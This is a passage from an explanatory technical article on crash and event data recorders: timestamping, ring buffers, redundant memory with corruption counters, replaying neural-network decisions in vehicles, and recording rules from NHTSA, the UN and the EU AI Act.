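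In the middle row, the engine speeds up while the pedal is apparently released. NHTSA attributes this to the recorder not sampling the values at the same time. The accelerator value changes only about every 524 milliseconds, so it may date from just before the driver pressed the pedal, while the speeds are newer.

That is possible, but the car would have had only about half a second to gain roughly 6 km/h. The same three rows could also appear if the throttle opened by itself and the startled driver then stamped on the wrong pedal. The brake column contradicts the driver's account in either case, but it doesn't show what started the surge. If each sample had carried its own time, the record would show whether the pedal or the engine speed rose first.

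The times must also agree across computers. Two clocks whose rates differ by 50 parts per million drift apart by 4.3 seconds a day, so the computers have to synchronise them or record the difference.

### Keeping the seconds before the trigger

A recorder must already be running when an unexpected crash happens, so it writes continuously into a ring buffer, a block of memory in which each new sample replaces the oldest. When a triggering event occurs, the recorder copies the buffer into permanent memory.

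The crash may cut the power at that moment, so a capacitor has to supply the energy for copying. If copying draws 0.5 watts for 0.2 seconds, it uses 0.1 joules. A capacitor of capacitance C that discharges from 12 to 6 volts supplies C(12² − 6²)/2 joules, so C must be about 1,900 microfarads. Copying for four times as long requires a capacitor four times as large.

The fault must not be able to stop or change the log, so the recorder needs its own processor, a checksum on each entry and sequence numbers that reveal missing entries. According to Barr, the task that controlled the throttle in Toyota's software also recorded most of the trouble codes, so its failure would have stopped both throttle control and the recording of those codes.

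Later events can erase a record too. The Toyota units that NHTSA described in 2011 store two or three events and overwrite the oldest. An airbag deployment locks the memory. If no airbag deploys, a few potholes could erase the record of a surge, because hitting a pothole can trigger a recording. A group within the engineering association IEEE told NHTSA that outsiders could also delete crash data through the car's diagnostic port.

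### Three copies and a counter

A successful correction removes the evidence of the error, so the software has to count corrections as it makes them. Daniels describes how the Airbus A380's landing-gear software did this. A hazard analysis identified the critical data, and the software kept three copies of each item, one inverted (every 0 replaced by a 1 and every 1 by a 0). The table shows the number 10 after a particle has flipped a bit in the first copy.

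| Copy | Stored bits | Value after undoing the inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01001010 | 74 |
| 2 | 00001010 | 10 |
| 3, inverted | 11110101 | 10 |

The software restored a corrupted copy from one of the others and recorded the number of corruptions in permanent memory, which keeps its contents without power.

The inversion guards against faults that affect all three copies in the same way. If a fault clears the whole block to zeros, three plain copies agree on 0. With one copy inverted, they decode to 0, 0 and 255, which reveals the fault. A simple majority vote would still choose 0 and count the event as a successful repair. A safer rule would accept a repair only if the copy that disagrees differs from the other two in a single bit, and otherwise treat the value as lost.

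The counter measures how often upsets occur in the memory, a rate that designers otherwise have to estimate. Suppose a fleet counts 200 corruptions in a million flight hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, and the software compares the copies ten times a second. The chance that an independent upset hits a second copy before the first is repaired is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for each corruption. Independent upsets would therefore make two copies wrong at the same time less than once in a trillion hours, so a single cause that damages several copies at once is a much more serious threat than two separate particles.

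A bare total cannot show what caused the corruptions. If each entry also holds the time, the copy and the changed bits, investigators can look for patterns:

- A burst in many aircraft on the same day suggests a solar storm.
- A steady rise in one unit suggests a defective chip.
- Random particles should hit each copy a third of the time. If 20 corrections in a row all concern copy 3, the chance is one in 3.5 billion, so either its memory is defective or the other two copies are going wrong together.

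At 16 bytes an entry, 1,000 entries take 16 kB.

The counter misses any error that is the same in all three copies, such as a wrong sensor reading that the software stores three times. It also misses errors in data that the hazard analysis did not class as critical, and upsets in the processor's registers or cache after the software has read a good copy. Nor does it count a corrupted copy that the program overwrites before the next comparison.

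A count of upsets is useful only if somebody collects it. The software Daniels worked on had counters designed to show how often upsets occurred. Two decades later, he did not have those figures and wrote that it would be interesting to know them.

### Replaying a network's decision

For a neural network, the raw value is the input, such as a camera image. The record must also include a fingerprint of the weights and the program, the output with its confidence, the score from any run-time monitor, and the internal state on which the decision depended. In the Tempe crash, the predicted path depended on earlier positions that the software had kept or discarded, so the last image alone would not explain the prediction.

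Engineers can use these data to rerun the same calculation on hardware known to be sound, which removes errors caused by a hardware fault but not learned errors.

| Output in the car | Output in the replay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | A hardware fault in the car, or an incomplete log |
| Wrong | The same wrong output | A learned error, a coding mistake or a bad input |
| Right | The same right output | The fault lies elsewhere in the system |

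The comparison must use the manufacturer's released weights, since a copy taken from the car might contain the same flipped bit. If the error recurs, someone still has to inspect the image to rule out a bad input, such as a frozen or misaligned picture.

A replay can differ from the original even when no hardware was faulty. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Such differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied classes the software chooses. Zheng and colleagues fixed the order in their GPU tests. If the car's software does not, engineers can repeat the replay many times to measure the normal scatter. A change in confidence from 0.501 to 0.499 may lie within that scatter, but a change from 0.02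 to 0.97 almost certainly does not.

Timing causes other differences. If an image arrives a few milliseconds late, the planning software may use the previous one, so the log must show which image each calculation used.

Missing frames or pixels changed by video compression can make an exact replay impossible. A fingerprint of each image, recorded as the image enters the network, shows whether the replay is using the same data, but it can't restore lost data. A replay also becomes less useful once its output differs from the original, because the later images were recorded while the car was acting on the original output.

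### How much data this takes

The table compares the data for 30 seconds of driving.

| Data | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 signals, 100 times a second | 20 × 100 × 4 bytes × 30 | 240 kB |
| Fingerprints of all images from eight cameras | 8 × 30 × 32 bytes × 30 | 230 kB |
| The images themselves, uncompressed | 8 × 30 × 1.2 MB × 30 | 8.6 GB |

The images take 36,000 times as much space as the signals. A car driven for an hour a day would need about 10.5 GB to store a year of signals, while its cameras produce a terabyte in one hour. It therefore makes sense to store signals and fingerprints continuously and full images only for selected moments. Compressing the 30 seconds of images to a fiftieth of their size would reduce them to about 170 MB. A person could still see what was on the road, but the compressed images would not always allow an exact replay.

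A continuous log reduces drivers' privacy. *Event Data Recorders* (2026), NHTSA's rule on crash recorders, answers privacy concerns partly by pointing out that the buffer overwrites everything except the data around certain crash events. A year of speeds and pedal positions would reveal much more about a driver, so a carmaker would need strict limits on who may read the log.

### Errors that trigger nothing

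A recorder that saves only selected moments needs a trigger, such as a collision, a failed check or a driver taking over. An error that neither a person nor the system notices sets off none of these. In the United States, Part 563, the federal regulation on event data recorders, sets the crash trigger at a speed change of 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Hard acceleration without an impact does not reach that threshold. A surge that the driver stops in time therefore leaves no crash record, although it might be the best evidence of a fault.

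Random samples do not depend on a trigger. Suppose a network makes a mistake once in 100 hours that lasts 10 seconds, and each car saves one random 10-second clip an hour. A clip overlaps a mistake with probability 20/360,000, or about one in 18,000, so a company needs about 54,000 clips for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one mistake. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would collect them in less than six days. A person or a different, more powerful network then has to check 150 hours of video. Random clips also show how often the conditions present during a mistake occur without one, which can't be learned from a collection of crashes.

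Outside reports are the other way to find unnoticed errors, as with the school-bus cameras in Austin. These reports often arrive days or weeks late, so the system has to keep its data that long. Cockpit voice recorders have the same problem because they record continuously and overwrite the oldest sound. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum recording length from 2 to 25 hours. That gives investigators until the next day to secure the recording, which is still not long enough for a complaint that arrives a week later.

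### What the rules require

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended the pre-crash recording required in American cars from 5 seconds at two samples a second to 20 seconds at ten, which is 200 samples of each signal instead of 10. The original deadline was September 2027, but carmakers objected that they would have to redesign memory and backup power, and some might have disabled their recorders. NHTSA therefore changed the schedule in May 2026. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars must comply from 1 September 2028, and all of them from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have another year.

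Safety campaigners opposed the delay, arguing that the change needs only minor software work and a little memory. NHTSA's estimate of $0.87 to $2.20 a vehicle supports them on the cost of parts, but it doesn't show how long a redesign takes. The rule applies only to cars that have a recorder. The campaigners say more than 99 per cent do.

The rule greatly improves the recording window and the sampling rate. NHTSA says the old rate could miss pedal errors that happen between two samples, and that the old window captured less than 1 per cent of the total time of events at intersections. But the rule does not require recorders to store raw sensor counts, a second, independent record of accelerator position, software versions or counts of corrected errors. Recording two hundred samples of an accepted pedal value instead of ten does not make it easier to tell whether the software was right to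 accept it.

The United Nations rules go further for cars that drive themselves. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, requires cars with automated lane keeping to carry a data storage system for automated driving, and the software version at each recorded event must be identifiable. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving in general. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the contracting countries have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do so.

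GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, an entry in an online database of vehicle rules, summarises what the new storage system must record. The system stores time-stamped events, such as the start and end of automated driving, departures from the conditions the system was designed for, and fallback responses. When a trigger such as a collision occurs, it also stores a detailed series of vehicle movements and sensor information. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working group on recorders also agreed to require camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, and has approved definitions for detected objects.

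Recording images together with detected objects would help investigators find learned errors, because they could see a pedestrian in an image and check whether the system had detected her. These records are less useful for replay, which also needs the internal state and the exact input. *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, by the British transport research company TRL, says the detailed series lets regulators compare the system's actual and expected behaviour. This comparison is possible only after a trigger. The working group has discussed triggers for near misses, but in March 2026 it was still clarifying what would count as a near miss and how the data would improve safety.

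The new regulation partly covers this gap by requiring manufacturers to continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026). Suppliers want limits on the stored data. Their European association, CLEPA, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that keeping non-essential data would needlessly raise cloud storage costs. The objection is reasonable for continuous video, but hardly for version fingerprints and error counters, which take a few kilobytes.

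These rules do not automatically apply to American cars. NHTSA treats crash recorders and data storage for automated driving as separate systems, and in May it declined to add an IEEE standard for automated-driving storage to its crash-recorder rule. If the United States votes for a global technical regulation on such storage, NHTSA must start a separate process to consider adopting it.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach, requiring high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations that could create a risk, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale and while it is in use. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. After an amendment in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as safety components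 in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Logging over a system's whole lifetime suits silent faults better than recording triggered by a crash, and keeping the logs for six months leaves time for outside reports. But apart from a short list for remote biometric identification, Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not specify which data to store. A provider might log only outputs and alarms, which would not be enough to tell a hardware fault from a learned error. The article also does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety legislation. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components under those laws.
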